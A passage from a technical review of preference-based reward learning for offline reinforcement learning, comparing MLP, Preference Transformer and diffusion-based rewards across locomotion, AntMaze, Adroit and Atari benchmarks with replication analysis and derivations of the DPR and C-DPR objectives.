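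On Robosuite the lead is two points, and the MLP did better on lift-mh. Kim and colleagues conclude that their model consistently outperforms the baselines on almost all tasks. It scored highest of the three learned rewards on nine of the twelve datasets, but only the AntMaze results and hopper-medium-replay show a clear difference from the MLP.

They also tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to the inputs of the policy and value functions. This lowered the transformer's scores and reduced the LSTM's average from 24.3 to 20.0 on AntMaze and from 71.0 to 51.9 on locomotion. The transformer stayed ahead of the LSTM in both domains. One of the transformer's scores rose, though, from 69.0 to 79.8 on hopper-medium-expert, but standard deviations on that dataset were about 30, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

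Since task rewards can miss things that judges care about, Kim and colleagues also rated trained AntMaze agents by eye. An evaluator (again one of the authors) watched two trajectories from agents trained on different rewards, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. Evaluators skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. Across 40 trials, they preferred the transformer's agents to those of the MLP and the LSTM, which agrees with the scores. Ratings of the locomotion agents would have been more informative, because the scores already differ most in AntMaze, and the task reward there is for reaching the goal, which judges also want.

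In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with the transformer reward learned a double backflip, while one trained with an MLP reward did not. They also show a triple backflip. These results are good evidence that the transformer can express a goal that depends on counting rotations. None of the twelve benchmark datasets has a goal of that kind, so the backflips do little to explain why the transformer did better on those datasets.

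### Human labels against scripted labels

If the transformer's advantage came from modelling human judgement more faithfully, it should shrink when a script supplies the labels, because scripted labels satisfy the MLP's assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested this on the same twelve datasets, again with IQL and eight seeds.

| Domain | MLP, scripted | LSTM, scripted | Transformer, scripted | Transformer's lead over MLP, scripted | Transformer's lead over MLP, human |
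|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 23.7 | 29.2 |
| Locomotion | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| Robosuite | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

On AntMaze, the transformer keeps about four fifths of its lead over the MLP when the labels are scripted. Scripted labels contain no human judgement, so better modelling of human judges can't be the main reason for the lead. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a better-shaped reward, which guides the agent more smoothly towards the goal. That is plausible for a maze, where the agent must travel a long way before reaching the goal, but the experiment doesn't test it. The lead may also exist just because the MLP was badly fitted.

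(The AntMaze script is a little mysterious. The task reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal, so a script that summed it would call most pairs a tie. Yet in the authors' example the script prefers the ant nearer to the goal, so it apparently used some measure of distance.)

On locomotion, the transformer loses its lead and the LSTM scores highest. The individual scores fit the argument from human psychology less clearly than this overall result appears to. With scripted labels, the transformer beat the MLP by 31 points on hopper-medium-replay (94.2 against 62.8) but lost by 41 on hopper-medium-expert (39.1 against 80.0). The near-tie between the two models combines these large differences in opposite directions, and scores on both datasets vary a lot between runs.

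Similarly, the transformer's average AntMaze score hardly changed when scripted labels replaced human labels, but the label source clearly mattered for individual datasets. The score fell from 42.4 to 23.1 on large-play and rose from 19.6 to 44.5 on large-diverse.

Kim and colleagues also had the script label the pairs they had judged themselves, and found high rates of disagreement between the two sets of labels on all tasks. They attribute this to the script, which does not capture the context of the behaviour. In one pair of Walker2d clips, for example, the script's choice did not account for a fall. They conclude that tests with scripted labels can mislead, and that the field needs a benchmark with human labels.

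Some of this disagreement follows from the instructions, however. Judges had to mark down an ant that was flipped or heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. They also had to mark down a Hopper that landed unsteadily and a Walker2d that slipped or used only one leg, even if it had travelled further. The locomotion task reward contains only forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying up, so a judge who follows the instructions will disagree with the script whenever an ungainly robot gets further. This is a good reason to prefer human labels, but it means the rate of disagreement partly measures how far the instructions depart from the task reward. The rate doesn't show that human judgements depend on history in a way an MLP can't represent, since a flipped ant, for example, is visible in a single state.

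### The same comparison with crowd workers

Yuan and colleagues built the benchmark that Kim and colleagues had asked for. They paid about 100 people, aged 18 to 45 and from a range of professions, to judge pairs of clips. They gave each worker written criteria and five example judgements with explanations. They also mixed in some pairs that experts had already judged, and discarded sets of labels whose accuracy on those pairs fell below a threshold.

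To check the procedure, they measured how often workers agreed with experts in a simulated driving task, a left turn at an intersection. Examples and filtering each improved agreement, which reached 98%. The criteria for that task have an unusually clear ranking, with reaching the finish and avoiding collisions first and speed second. Agreement about a robot's gait could easily be lower.

Each dataset had 2,000 comparisons, two to twenty times as many as in the 2023 experiment. The locomotion and AntMaze segments were also twice as long, at 200 steps. Yuan and colleagues adapted the public code of Preference Transformer and kept its small one-layer design. Their MLP was stronger than the one from 2023, with three layers instead of two and a bounded output. They also trained three copies of the MLP together, but only a single transformer. They trained agents with IQL, CQL and TD3BC, using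 three seeds each. The averages cover nine locomotion, six AntMaze and nine Adroit datasets, with both learned rewards trained on crowd labels.

| Algorithm | Domain | MLP | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 73.3 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| IQL | AntMaze | 55.9 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| IQL | Adroit | 49.3 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 50.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 37.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
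| CQL | Adroit | 40.2 | 42.2 | 2.1 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 51.9 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| TD3BC | AntMaze | 23.8 | 25.4 | 19.3 |
| TD3BC | Adroit | 1.8 | 5.6 | 14.2 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the transformer has superior stability and average performance, particularly on tasks with sparse rewards. The claim about averages is right if we count rows, since the transformer is ahead in eight of the nine. But five of those eight leads are below five points, and the results on individual datasets weaken several of them.

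The transformer's average lead of 4.8 points over the MLP on Adroit with IQL comes mostly from one dataset, hammer-expert. The transformer scored 126.5 there, while the MLP scored 91.2 with a standard deviation of 62.3 over three runs. Two runs at 127 and one at 19 would give about the same MLP result, so a single failed run probably explains the gap. Without hammer-expert, the transformer averages 45.0 and the MLP 44.1.

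The remark about sparse rewards fits CQL on AntMaze, where the transformer gains 13 points and wins on five of six datasets, though it loses on large-play by 25. It fits the other algorithms poorly. With IQL, the two rewards tie on AntMaze. With TD3BC, agents score close to 0 on the medium and large mazes under every reward, including the task reward, so the AntMaze average depends on the two smallest mazes. The largest lead in the table, 20 points with TD3BC, is on locomotion, where the task reward is dense.

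A reward model can also raise an agent's score for reasons unrelated to how well it captures the judges' preferences. On Adroit, CQL agents trained on the task reward score 2.1, while those trained on learned rewards score above 40, because CQL fails on all three expert datasets with the task reward and succeeds with the learned ones. This is probably because something like the scale of the learned rewards suits CQL better, not because they describe a task such as hammering a nail more accurately.

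### Why the AntMaze gap closed

IQL is the only algorithm that both experiments used, and four AntMaze datasets appear in both. On those four, IQL agents trained on the transformer reward averaged 49.4 in 2023 and 51.1 in the later benchmark, so that result replicated well. The average for agents trained on the MLP reward rose from 20.2 to 51.7, which closed the gap. In the later benchmark, both averages are within two points of the 52.9 reached with the task reward.

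The MLP's setup differed between the two studies in at least four ways: the number of comparisons, the length of the segments, the network and the judges. A small side experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives some evidence about which mattered. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored 42.8 with an MLP reward trained on 100 randomly chosen comparisons and 87.1 with one trained on all 2,000, so more labels help a great deal. But 42.8 is also far better than the 11.6 that Kim and colleagues got with 500 comparisons, which suggests that the network, the segments or the labels themselves mattered as well. Choosing the pairs on which the three copies of the MLP disagreed most raised the score with 100 comparisons to 63.3.

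The transformer may need fewer labels than the MLP, which would be an advantage because labels are the expensive part. The evidence is consistent with this, since the transformer reached 65 to 70 on the medium mazes with 100 comparisons. Testing whether it needs fewer labels would require training it and the 2024 version of the MLP side by side on AntMaze with 100 comparisons, which none of these experiments did.

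### Three results on one dataset

The locomotion results don't replicate nearly as well. Pang and colleagues reran the MLP and transformer rewards as baselines for their own diffusion reward, using the code and labels of Yuan and colleagues but five seeds instead of three. That makes three tests of the two rewards on hopper-medium-replay with human labels and IQL (mean and standard deviation):

| Experiment | Comparisons | MLP | Transformer |
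|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 500, by the authors | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 84.5 ± 4.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2,000, by crowd workers | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| Pang and colleagues | the same 2,000 | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 88.8 ± 2.3 |

On this dataset, the transformer beats the MLP by 73 points in one comparison, loses by 64 in the next, and roughly ties in the third. The transformer trails on locomotion with IQL in the 2024 benchmark only because of this dataset. Without it, the transformer averages 74.9 and the MLP 71.6.

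With CQL, the same dataset favours the transformer. Yuan and colleagues report scores of 1.8 for the MLP and 53.0 for the transformer. The transformer leads by 5.5 points on locomotion overall, but this lead disappears when the dataset is excluded (56.2 against 56.0). In the rerun, both rewards failed on this dataset, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8.

A small standard deviation in these tables does not guarantee that another team would get a similar score. One transformer score was 22.7 ± 0.8 in the 2024 benchmark but 88.8 in the rerun. With TD3BC on hopper-medium, the transformer's score fell from 99.4 ± 0.9 to 22.4 ± 11.0. The benchmark's spread over seeds did not capture whatever differed between the two teams. Perhaps its three runs shared one trained reward model, so an unusually good or bad one affected all of them, or perhaps some setting or software version differed.

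### What the rerun does to small differences

Pang and colleagues repeated the experiments on the nine locomotion datasets with all three algorithms and with both crowd and scripted labels, but did not run AntMaze. Each average below is calculated from the nine individual scores, because some of the printed averages don't match them. For the transformer with crowd labels, the printed averages are 71.5 for IQL and 51.8 for TD3BC, but the individual scores average 75.7 and 53.8.

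| Labels | Algorithm | MLP, Yuan and colleagues | MLP, Pang and colleagues | Transformer, Yuan and colleagues | Transformer, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | IQL | 73.3 | 72.4 | 69.1 | 75.7 |
| Crowd | CQL | 50.1 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| Crowd | TD3BC | 51.9 | 45.9 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| Scripted | IQL | 73.8 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 61.9 |
| Scripted | CQL | 50.9 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
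| Scripted | TD3BC | 74.9 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The transformer with TD3BC and crowd labels dropped by 18 points (20 using the printed average), which removes more than half of the biggest lead in the 2024 benchmark. Across the six pairs of runs, the MLP's average changed by 2.7 points and the transformer's by 7.1. The transformer was therefore less stable than the MLP in these runs, though six pairs is a small sample.

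A difference of three or four points between two reward models is therefore smaller than the change we can expect when someone else runs the same code on the same labels. With IQL and crowd labels, the MLP is ahead by 4 points in one team's results and the transformer is ahead by 3 in the other's. The winner also depends on which average is taken from the rerun, since the printed figures put the MLP ahead by about one point. With TD3BC, a difference would need to be about 20 points to be reliable.

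With CQL and crowd labels, the transformer leads by about 5 points on average in both the 2024 benchmark and the rerun, but this isn't a solid replication because the leads come mainly from different datasets. In the 2024 benchmark the lead comes from hopper-medium-replay, as described above. In the rerun most of it comes from halfcheetah-medium-expert, where the transformer scored 91.5 and the MLP 59.5. The two rewards were only two points apart on that dataset in the 2024 benchmark.

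One pattern holds in both experiments. With TD3BC, the transformer beats the MLP on crowd labels (by 20 and 8 points) and loses to it on scripted labels (by 12 and 9). With IQL, the MLP also wins on scripted labels. This is roughly what one would expect if the transformer's extra flexibility helps with human judgements but hurts when a plain sum of rewards explains the labels exactly.

This evidence is only suggestive. Both teams used the same crowd labels, so any quirk in those labels would affect both sets of results. Much of the pattern with TD3BC also comes from the MLP, which scores about 25 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones, while its score with IQL hardly changes. If the MLP had simply modeled the judges' preferences poorly, its score with IQL should have dropped too. TD3BC seems to be sensitive to some feature of the MLP's reward.

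### Crowd labels can beat the script

Agents trained on scripted labels often score no higher than agents trained on crowd labels, even though the scripted labels are computed from the task reward, which the scores measure. Yuan and colleagues trained CQL agents on five Atari games using an image-based reward model, and crowd labels gave higher scores than scripted ones on all five. The difference was negligible on Pong (18.6 against 18.5) but large on Breakout (33.5 against 3.0), although training on the task reward itself gave 79.9 on Breakout.

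In three driving scenarios with IQL, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors. Most of the difference between crowd and scripted labels came from the left turn, where crowd labels led to 70% success and scripted labels to 52%, but scripted labels did slightly better in the scenario where other cars cut in.

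Yuan and colleagues argue that scripted labels are short-sighted and that people judge behaviour from a more global view. A clip from Breakout lasts 40 frames, or two seconds. If neither clip contains a point, the script has no basis for choosing between them, but a person may see that one paddle is about to miss the ball. This difference between human and scripted labels doesn't depend on a transformer, because the Atari reward model was a convolutional network. It can also be larger than the difference between reward architectures, so results for one kind of label shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other.

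### Later comparisons

Later papers often mention Preference Transformer, but they don't always test it again. Pang and colleagues compare their method with others, including Inverse Preference Learning (which needs no separate reward model), and list Preference Transformer at 84.5, 69, 71.2 and 110.1 on the Hopper and Walker2d datasets. These scores match the 2023 ones almost exactly, so they were evidently copied and add no independent support.

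*PrefMoE* (2026) includes among its baselines an MLP reward and PrefMMT, a newer transformer with separate encoders for states and actions. It tests them on six locomotion datasets and two AntMaze datasets, all labeled by crowd workers, and on five Meta-World tasks. Because PrefMMT has no importance weights, comparing it with an MLP can show whether reading the history helps, but not whether the weights in the 2023 design do. One of the locomotion datasets is hopper-medium-replay, where results have depended more on which team ran the experiment than on which reward model it used.

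## How can a diffusion model act as a reward function?

A diffusion model can score a step of behaviour by how well it removes noise from that step. Pang and colleagues train a diffusion model on labelled segments so that its denoising error is low for steps from preferred segments and high for steps from rejected ones, and they convert low errors into high rewards. DPR (Diffusion Preference-based Reward) uses the error itself, while C-DPR (Conditional DPR) compares the errors the same network makes when given a positive label and a negative label.

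Both versions take only the current state and action as input, like an MLP reward, so they lack the history and importance weights of Preference Transformer. They also classify single steps as preferred or rejected instead of using the Bradley-Terry comparison of segment totals. This change in the loss could matter as much as the diffusion model.

### Denoising error measures resemblance

A one-number example shows how the error can grow with distance from the training data. Suppose every training example is the number 1 and the noise level has $\bar\alpha = 0.64$. The noisy input is then $0.8 + 0.6\epsilon$, and a well-trained network recovers the noise exactly by subtracting 0.8 and dividing by 0.6. If the same network receives a noisy 2, its input is $1.6 + 0.6\epsilon$, the same calculation returns $\epsilon + 1.33$, and the squared error is 1.78. For a noisy 1.5, the squared error is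 0.44.

In this example, the error is the squared distance from 1 multiplied by $\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$. The 2 has an error of 9 with little noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.9$) and 0.25 with a lot of noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.2$). Low noise levels therefore pick up small departures from the training data, while high levels pick up only large ones, which is a reason to measure the error at several levels. Real data are spread out, so a network can't recover the noise exactly even for familiar examples, but its error is usually lower on them than on unfamiliar ones.

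The two segments of a pair in a preference dataset come from the same recordings, often from the same policy, and contain many similar steps. A diffusion model trained only on the preferred segments would therefore denoise most of the rejected ones well too, so its error would not separate good behaviour from bad. Pang and colleagues also train the network to make large errors on the rejected steps, and most of the separation has to come from this training.

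### Diffusion models as discriminators

The method comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert that don't include rewards. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. The discriminator and the agent train against each other, and this training is often brittle and unstable.

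DiffAIL and DRAIL (diffusion-reward adversarial imitation learning), both from 2024, use a diffusion model as the discriminator. DRAIL aims to give the agent smoother and more robust rewards. Pang and colleagues follow DiffAIL in averaging over all noise levels. In C-DPR, they also follow DRAIL in giving the network a label as an extra input.

The label "preferred" is a judgement of a whole segment and can be false of many steps inside it, whereas the label "expert" in imitation learning describes where a step came from, so it is true of every step in an expert's recording. GAIL also keeps training its discriminator on the agent's latest behaviour, while Pang and colleagues train theirs once, on a fixed set of comparisons.

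### From an error to a reward

The paper's third version has a new title built around the diffusion classifier, and the formulas below come from the text whose abstract presents DPR in those terms. The data point is one step, with its state and action joined into a single vector. If $E_t$ is the denoising error at noise level $t$, DPR first turns it into a number between 0 and 1,

$$D_t = e^{-E_t},$$

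and then averages over the $T$ noise levels to get the reward:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 - D_t).$$

At a single noise level, the numbers look like this:

| Denoising error | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reward has no upper limit. An error of 0.01 gives 4.61, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3. A few very small errors can therefore dominate the average. For example, a step with errors of 0.1 and 3 at two noise levels gets a reward of 1.20, while a step with an error of 1.55 at both levels gets 0.24, even though the average error is the same. The errors also depend on the random noise. The formula averages over noise levels but not over repeated draws at each level, so scoring the same step twice can give different rewards.

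The reward is also never negative, so unless someone shifts it, it encourages staying upright in Hopper and Walker2d regardless of what the judges preferred. This bias could raise scores on these tasks even if the reward doesn't model the preferences any better.

Scoring takes more computation than with an MLP reward. Pang and colleagues use 10 noise levels, so a dataset of a million steps needs 10 million passes through the network, or 20 million with C-DPR, which runs the network twice per level. They found that agents generally improved with more levels, but 10 and 20 gave comparable results, so they chose 10 to save computation. The extra computation is manageable because the network is small and a researcher can store the rewards after one round of scoring.

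### From segment totals to single steps

Pang and colleagues start from an objective that still uses sums over segments. For a preferred segment $A$ and a rejected segment $B$, they want to maximise

$$\log \sum_{h \in A} D_h + \log \sum_{h \in B} (1 - D_h),$$

where $h$ runs over the steps and each $D_h$ uses a randomly drawn noise level. They give two objections to this objective: it constrains only the totals, and it is prone to numerical instability. They replace it with a lower bound based on Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. For $H$ numbers $x_h$ between 0 and 1, it gives

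$$\log \sum_{h=1}^{H} x_h \;\ge\; \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log x_h + \log H.$$

The term $\log H$ is a constant and $1/H$ only rescales the result, so both can go. What remains is the objective that DPR maximises:

$$\sum_{h \in A} \log D_h + \sum_{h \in B} \log(1 - D_h).$$

This is the standard objective for training a binary classifier. Every step of the preferred segment is a positive example, and every step of the rejected segment is a negative example.

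The inequality is correct, but the new objective favours different solutions. In a preferred segment of two steps, $D$ values of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both sum to 1, so the original objective scores them equally. The new objective gives the first solution $\log 0.9 + \log 0.1 = -2.41$ and the second $2 \log 0.5 = -1.39$, so it scores the second higher. The original objective allowed the model to attribute the preference to one step and not the other. The new one penalises any low value in a preferred segment, so its credit assignment rests on the assumption that all the steps were good.

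Since $\log D = -E$, the half of the objective for preferred steps is the usual training loss of a diffusion model. The half for rejected steps raises the error $E$, with a gradient of magnitude $1/(e^{E} - 1)$, which is 9.5 at an error of 0.1, 0.58 at an error of 1 and 0.05 at an error of 3. It therefore acts mostly on rejected steps that the network still denoises well and has almost no effect on those it already denoises badly.

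The objective has no term for ties. Pang and colleagues assume that the segment in the preferred position is at least as good as the other. If a tie stays in the data, the objective treats one segment's steps as good and the other's as bad, even though the segments are equally good.

### C-DPR compares two errors

Pang and colleagues worry that DPR draws an absolute line from relative information. A segment can win its comparison because the alternative was terrible, and still be worse than a segment that lost to an excellent one. C-DPR is their response. The diffusion network gets the preference label as an additional input and denoises every step twice, once with the positive label and once with the negative label. With $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the two errors,

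$$D^c = \frac{e^{-E^+}}{e^{-E^+} + e^{-E^-}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E^- - E^+)}}.$$

$D^c$ is the logistic function of $E^- - E^+$, the error with the negative label minus the error with the positive label. Training uses the same objective as DPR with $D^c$ in place of $D$, so the error should be smaller with the positive label for steps from preferred segments and with the negative label for steps from rejected segments. The reward is again the average of $-\log(1 - D^c)$ over the noise levels. At a single level, this simplifies to $\log(1 + e^{E^- - E^+})$.

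| $E^+$ | $E^-$ | $D^c$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 10.5 | 11.5 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

Comparing errors in this way makes sense because an ordinary diffusion model's denoising error, suitably weighted, indicates how improbable a data point is. If one model is trained on preferred steps and another on rejected steps, the difference between their errors on a step estimates how much more likely that step is among the preferred ones. If both groups are equally large, the logistic function converts this difference into the probability that the step came from a preferred segment.

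However, C-DPR's training doesn't guarantee that the errors have this meaning. Its objective uses only the difference between the errors with the two labels, so it doesn't require the network to remove noise well. For example, the last row of the table has the same reward as the first, although the network denoises very badly with either label. DPR does require the network to denoise well, at least for preferred steps.

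DPR and C-DPR may therefore treat unfamiliar steps differently. A step unlike anything in the labelled segments should have a high error, which in DPR means a reward near 0. In C-DPR, both errors may rise together, leaving a difference near 0 and a middling reward of about 0.69. Only DPR would then steer an agent away from unfamiliar behaviour. Pang and colleagues don't test this.

The DPR paper describes the formula for $D^c$ as a Bradley-Terry model for single steps. It has the same logistic form, but the Bradley-Terry model in the usual loss compares two segments, while C-DPR compares two labels for one step, and the other segment of the pair doesn't enter the calculation. In both DPR and C-DPR, the preferred and rejected segments sit in separate sums, so shuffling the pairings across the dataset would leave the objective unchanged. The objective uses only whether each segment was preferred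 or rejected, not which segment it was compared with. A mediocre segment that beat a terrible one is therefore still treated as preferred, which is the problem that C-DPR was supposed to address.

### What the classifier learns about a step

The same kind of step will usually occur in both piles. Suppose a fraction $p$ of its occurrences are in preferred segments. The preferred occurrences push its error down with a force of 1 each and the rejected ones push it up with a force of $1/(e^E - 1)$. The two balance when

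$$p = \frac{1 - p}{e^{E} - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{-E} = D = p.$$

If the network can set the error of each kind of step separately, DPR learns the fraction $p$ of a step's occurrences that are on the winning side, and the reward is $-\log(1 - p)$. C-DPR has the same optimum, $D^c = p$. A step that occurs equally often on both sides gets a reward of 0.69, one that is on the winning side nine times out of ten gets 2.30, and one that is there one time out of ten gets 0.11.

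DPR's reward is more sensible than the assumption behind it suggests, because the false labels partly cancel over many comparisons. DPR labels a stumble in the middle of good walking as good whenever its segment wins, but segments with stumbles should win less often than others. If they win 30% of their comparisons, the stumble gets a reward of 0.36, while ordinary strides, which appear about equally often in winning and losing segments, get 0.69. Random pairing also makes the lack of information about the opposing segment less harmful, because better segments win more often against random opponents.

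The assumption is nearly true in some datasets. Suppose a medium-expert dataset is half medium segments and half expert segments, and its judges always prefer an expert segment to a medium one but choose at random between two of the same kind. An expert segment then wins 75% of its comparisons and a medium segment 25%, so steps found only in expert runs get a reward of 1.39 and steps found only in medium runs get 0.29. Treating every step of an expert segment as good does little harm here because the expert is better nearly all the time.

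A problem arises when a step appears often in winning segments for a reason unrelated to the step. Suppose each segment has two steps, and judges like step $x$ but don't care about $y$ or $z$. In eight comparisons, a segment with $x$ and $y$ beats one that has two $z$ steps. In two more, a segment with $y$ and $z$ is compared to one that has two $z$ steps, and each wins once.

| Step | Times in preferred segments | Times in rejected segments | $D$ | DPR reward |
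|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 8 | 0 | approaches 1 | grows without limit |
| $y$ | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| $z$ | 3 | 19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The last two comparisons are direct evidence that $y$ is no better than $z$. A Bradley-Terry model therefore gives $y$ and $z$ equal rewards and attributes the eight wins to $x$. The step classifier gives $y$ a reward about 16 times that of $z$, because $y$ happened to accompany $x$. An agent trained on the classifier's rewards would have an incentive to seek out $y$ even without $x$.

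This difference also arises in regression. Looking at each variable separately mixes its effect with those of variables that tend to occur alongside it, while fitting all the variables together can separate them. Bradley-Terry fits the steps of a segment together, but its advantage depends on overlap between comparisons. Without the last two comparisons in the example, it could not separate $x$ from $y$ either.

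### The network and the loss change together

Pang and colleagues give two accounts of what was wrong with earlier reward models. In their abstract, they blame the mismatch between labels on whole segments and rewards for single steps, which is a problem with the loss. In their list of contributions, they say that MLPs and transformers are inadequate for modelling rewards, which would be a problem with the network.

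The second account is hard to reconcile with the network DPR uses. Its diffusion model is itself an MLP, with four hidden layers of 128 units, trained to output a noise vector instead of a reward. It has about 49,000 weights, excluding the input and output connections, compared with 131,000 in a single copy of the MLP baseline from Yuan and colleagues. If DPR gives better rewards, the cause must be the noise, the use of the denoising error as the output, or the step-level loss, rather than a bigger or more elaborate network.

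An experiment could separate these by varying the way of scoring a step and the loss independently:

| How the model scores a step | Bradley-Terry loss on segment totals | Classification loss on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output of a network | MLP baseline | Not tested |
| Denoising error | Not tested | DPR and C-DPR |

The paper has no experiment for either empty cell. One could easily test the upper right cell by training the baseline MLP to output a number $D$ between 0 and 1, labeling every step of a preferred segment 1 and every step of a rejected segment 0, and using $-\log(1 - D)$ as the reward. If agents trained on this reward did as well as agents trained on DPR, the diffusion model would be unnecessary. To test the lower left cell, one could use the negative denoising error as the reward of each step, sum it over each segment, and train with the usual cross-entropy loss.

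The loss alone could plausibly make a difference. Over 200-step segments, an average reward gap of 0.025 per step adds up to a gap of 5. The Bradley-Terry probability is then 0.993, so training has little left to correct. A step classifier with the same gap of 0.025 (before the logistic function) would output about 0.503 for one kind of step and 0.497 for the other, so training would keep widening the gap. Rescaling the learned Bradley-Terry rewards also widens the gap, but it magnifies errors in the rewards of individual steps.

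The diffusion model could also help by smoothing the reward. The network is trained only on noisy versions of steps, and at high noise levels the noisy versions of similar steps are almost the same, so it can hardly give two nearby steps very different errors there. This should make it harder to memorise the labels of individual segments, which was also the hope behind DRAIL. If that is the main benefit, adding noise to the inputs of an ordinary MLP classifier might achieve much of it with a single pass per step.

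Pang and colleagues say in their conclusion that they don't know why their approach outperforms the traditional Bradley-Terry model. They also say that dividing the steps into two groups may leave a gap between the learned reward and the actual one, and name this as the main problem for future work.

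## Do agents trained on diffusion rewards perform better?

Agents trained on diffusion rewards performed better in Pang and colleagues' experiments. On locomotion with crowd labels, agents trained with C-DPR outscored those trained with an MLP reward by 25 points with CQL, 7 with IQL and 35 with TD3BC. The two large gaps come mostly from datasets on which the MLP's agents failed, and several results suggest that they failed because of the scale or zero point of their rewards, not because the rewards fit people's preferences poorly. The 7-point gap with IQL is better evidence of an improvement. No other team appears to have published a rerun of these experiments, and no later paper appears to use DPR as a baseline.

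### The main experiment

Pang and colleagues trained the diffusion rewards on the same 2,000 crowd comparisons per dataset that they used to rerun the MLP and the transformer. They again used five random seeds and tested each agent on ten trajectories. The scores come from the second version of the paper, before its title changed. The averages below are again calculated from the nine individual locomotion scores.

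| Algorithm | MLP | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| IQL | 72.4 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| TD3BC | 45.9 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 76.5 |

The diffusion rewards work about equally well with all three algorithms. C-DPR's averages lie within 4 points of each other, while the MLP's differ by more than 26. That would help anyone who doesn't know in advance which algorithm suits a task. C-DPR's results also vary less between seeds. With TD3BC, the standard deviation over seeds averages 2.5 points for C-DPR and 17 for the MLP.

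With IQL, C-DPR scores higher than the MLP on eight of the nine datasets and leads it by 7 points on average. That lead is probably not due to one team's setup, because the MLP's average with IQL and crowd labels changed by only about one point between the experiments of Yuan and colleagues and the rerun. DPR leads the MLP by 6 points on average but scores higher on only six datasets.

C-DPR's lead over the transformer is much less secure. With IQL it is 3.6 points, and more than half of that lead comes from walker2d-medium-replay, where the transformer's standard deviation is 17. The misprinted transformer average makes the lead look like 7.8 points. With TD3BC the lead is 27 points, but Yuan and colleagues got an average of 71.8 from the transformer with the same labels and algorithm, which would reduce the lead to 9 points.

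### Where the MLP fails

With CQL, four datasets account for about 90% of C-DPR's lead over the MLP. The largest difference is on hopper-medium-replay:

| Algorithm | MLP | DPR | C-DPR | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.3 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 95.1 |
| IQL | 91.7 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 97.4 |
| TD3BC | 46.7 | 92.6 | 90.7 | 64.4 |

Agents trained on the MLP's reward score 2 with CQL and 92 with IQL, although both learned from the same kind of reward, fitted to the same comparisons. If the reward had misrepresented what the judges wanted, the IQL agents should have done badly too. CQL can learn from this dataset, since it reaches 95 with the task reward. The problem must lie in how CQL and this learned reward interact.

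TD3BC produces more failures of this kind. On walker2d-medium-expert, the MLP averages 70.8 with a standard deviation of 45.9, which is roughly what three runs near 108 and two near 15 would produce. C-DPR scores 110.1 there with a standard deviation of 0.6. C-DPR beats the MLP by more than 20 points on seven of the nine datasets.

One could try to fix the MLP's rewards by rescaling them or adding a constant before training the agent, neither of which would change which segments the model prefers. If either change brought CQL and TD3BC up to the level of IQL, the diffusion model would lose most of its advantage with those algorithms. Pang and colleagues do not report testing this.

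### The robot hand

Pang and colleagues also tested on the human and cloned datasets of the three Adroit tasks. With CQL, the average score is between 4 and 5 for all four learned rewards, and with TD3BC it ranges from just below 0 for C-DPR to about 2 for DPR. The task reward does about as badly with either algorithm, so these results can't distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

IQL does produce a difference. The MLP averages 20.1, the transformer 21.3, DPR 25.2 and C-DPR 29.0, while the task reward gives 28.6. As usual on Adroit, the pen task decides the average:

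| Dataset | MLP | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 57.2 ± 14.4 | 62.3 ± 8.6 | 72.8 ± 7.6 | 88.3 ± 10.4 | 78.5 ± 8.2 |
| pen-cloned | 57.7 ± 17.4 | 60.5 ± 13.5 | 69.1 ± 13.9 | 70.4 ± 10.4 | 83.4 ± 8.2 |

The two pen datasets account for more than four fifths of C-DPR's lead over the MLP. Its 31-point lead on pen-human is about four times its standard error, but its 13-point lead on pen-cloned could be due to chance. On the door and hammer datasets, agents score below 7 with every reward. Adroit therefore shows one clear gain, on one dataset with one algorithm. The gain is still useful evidence because the agents trained on the MLP's rewards had not collapsed on that dataset.

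### Scripted labels

If the diffusion model's advantage came from a better account of human judgement, it should mostly vanish with scripted labels. These are the locomotion averages, again calculated from the individual scores:

| Algorithm | MLP | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 55.3 | 59.7 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| IQL | 73.3 | 61.9 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
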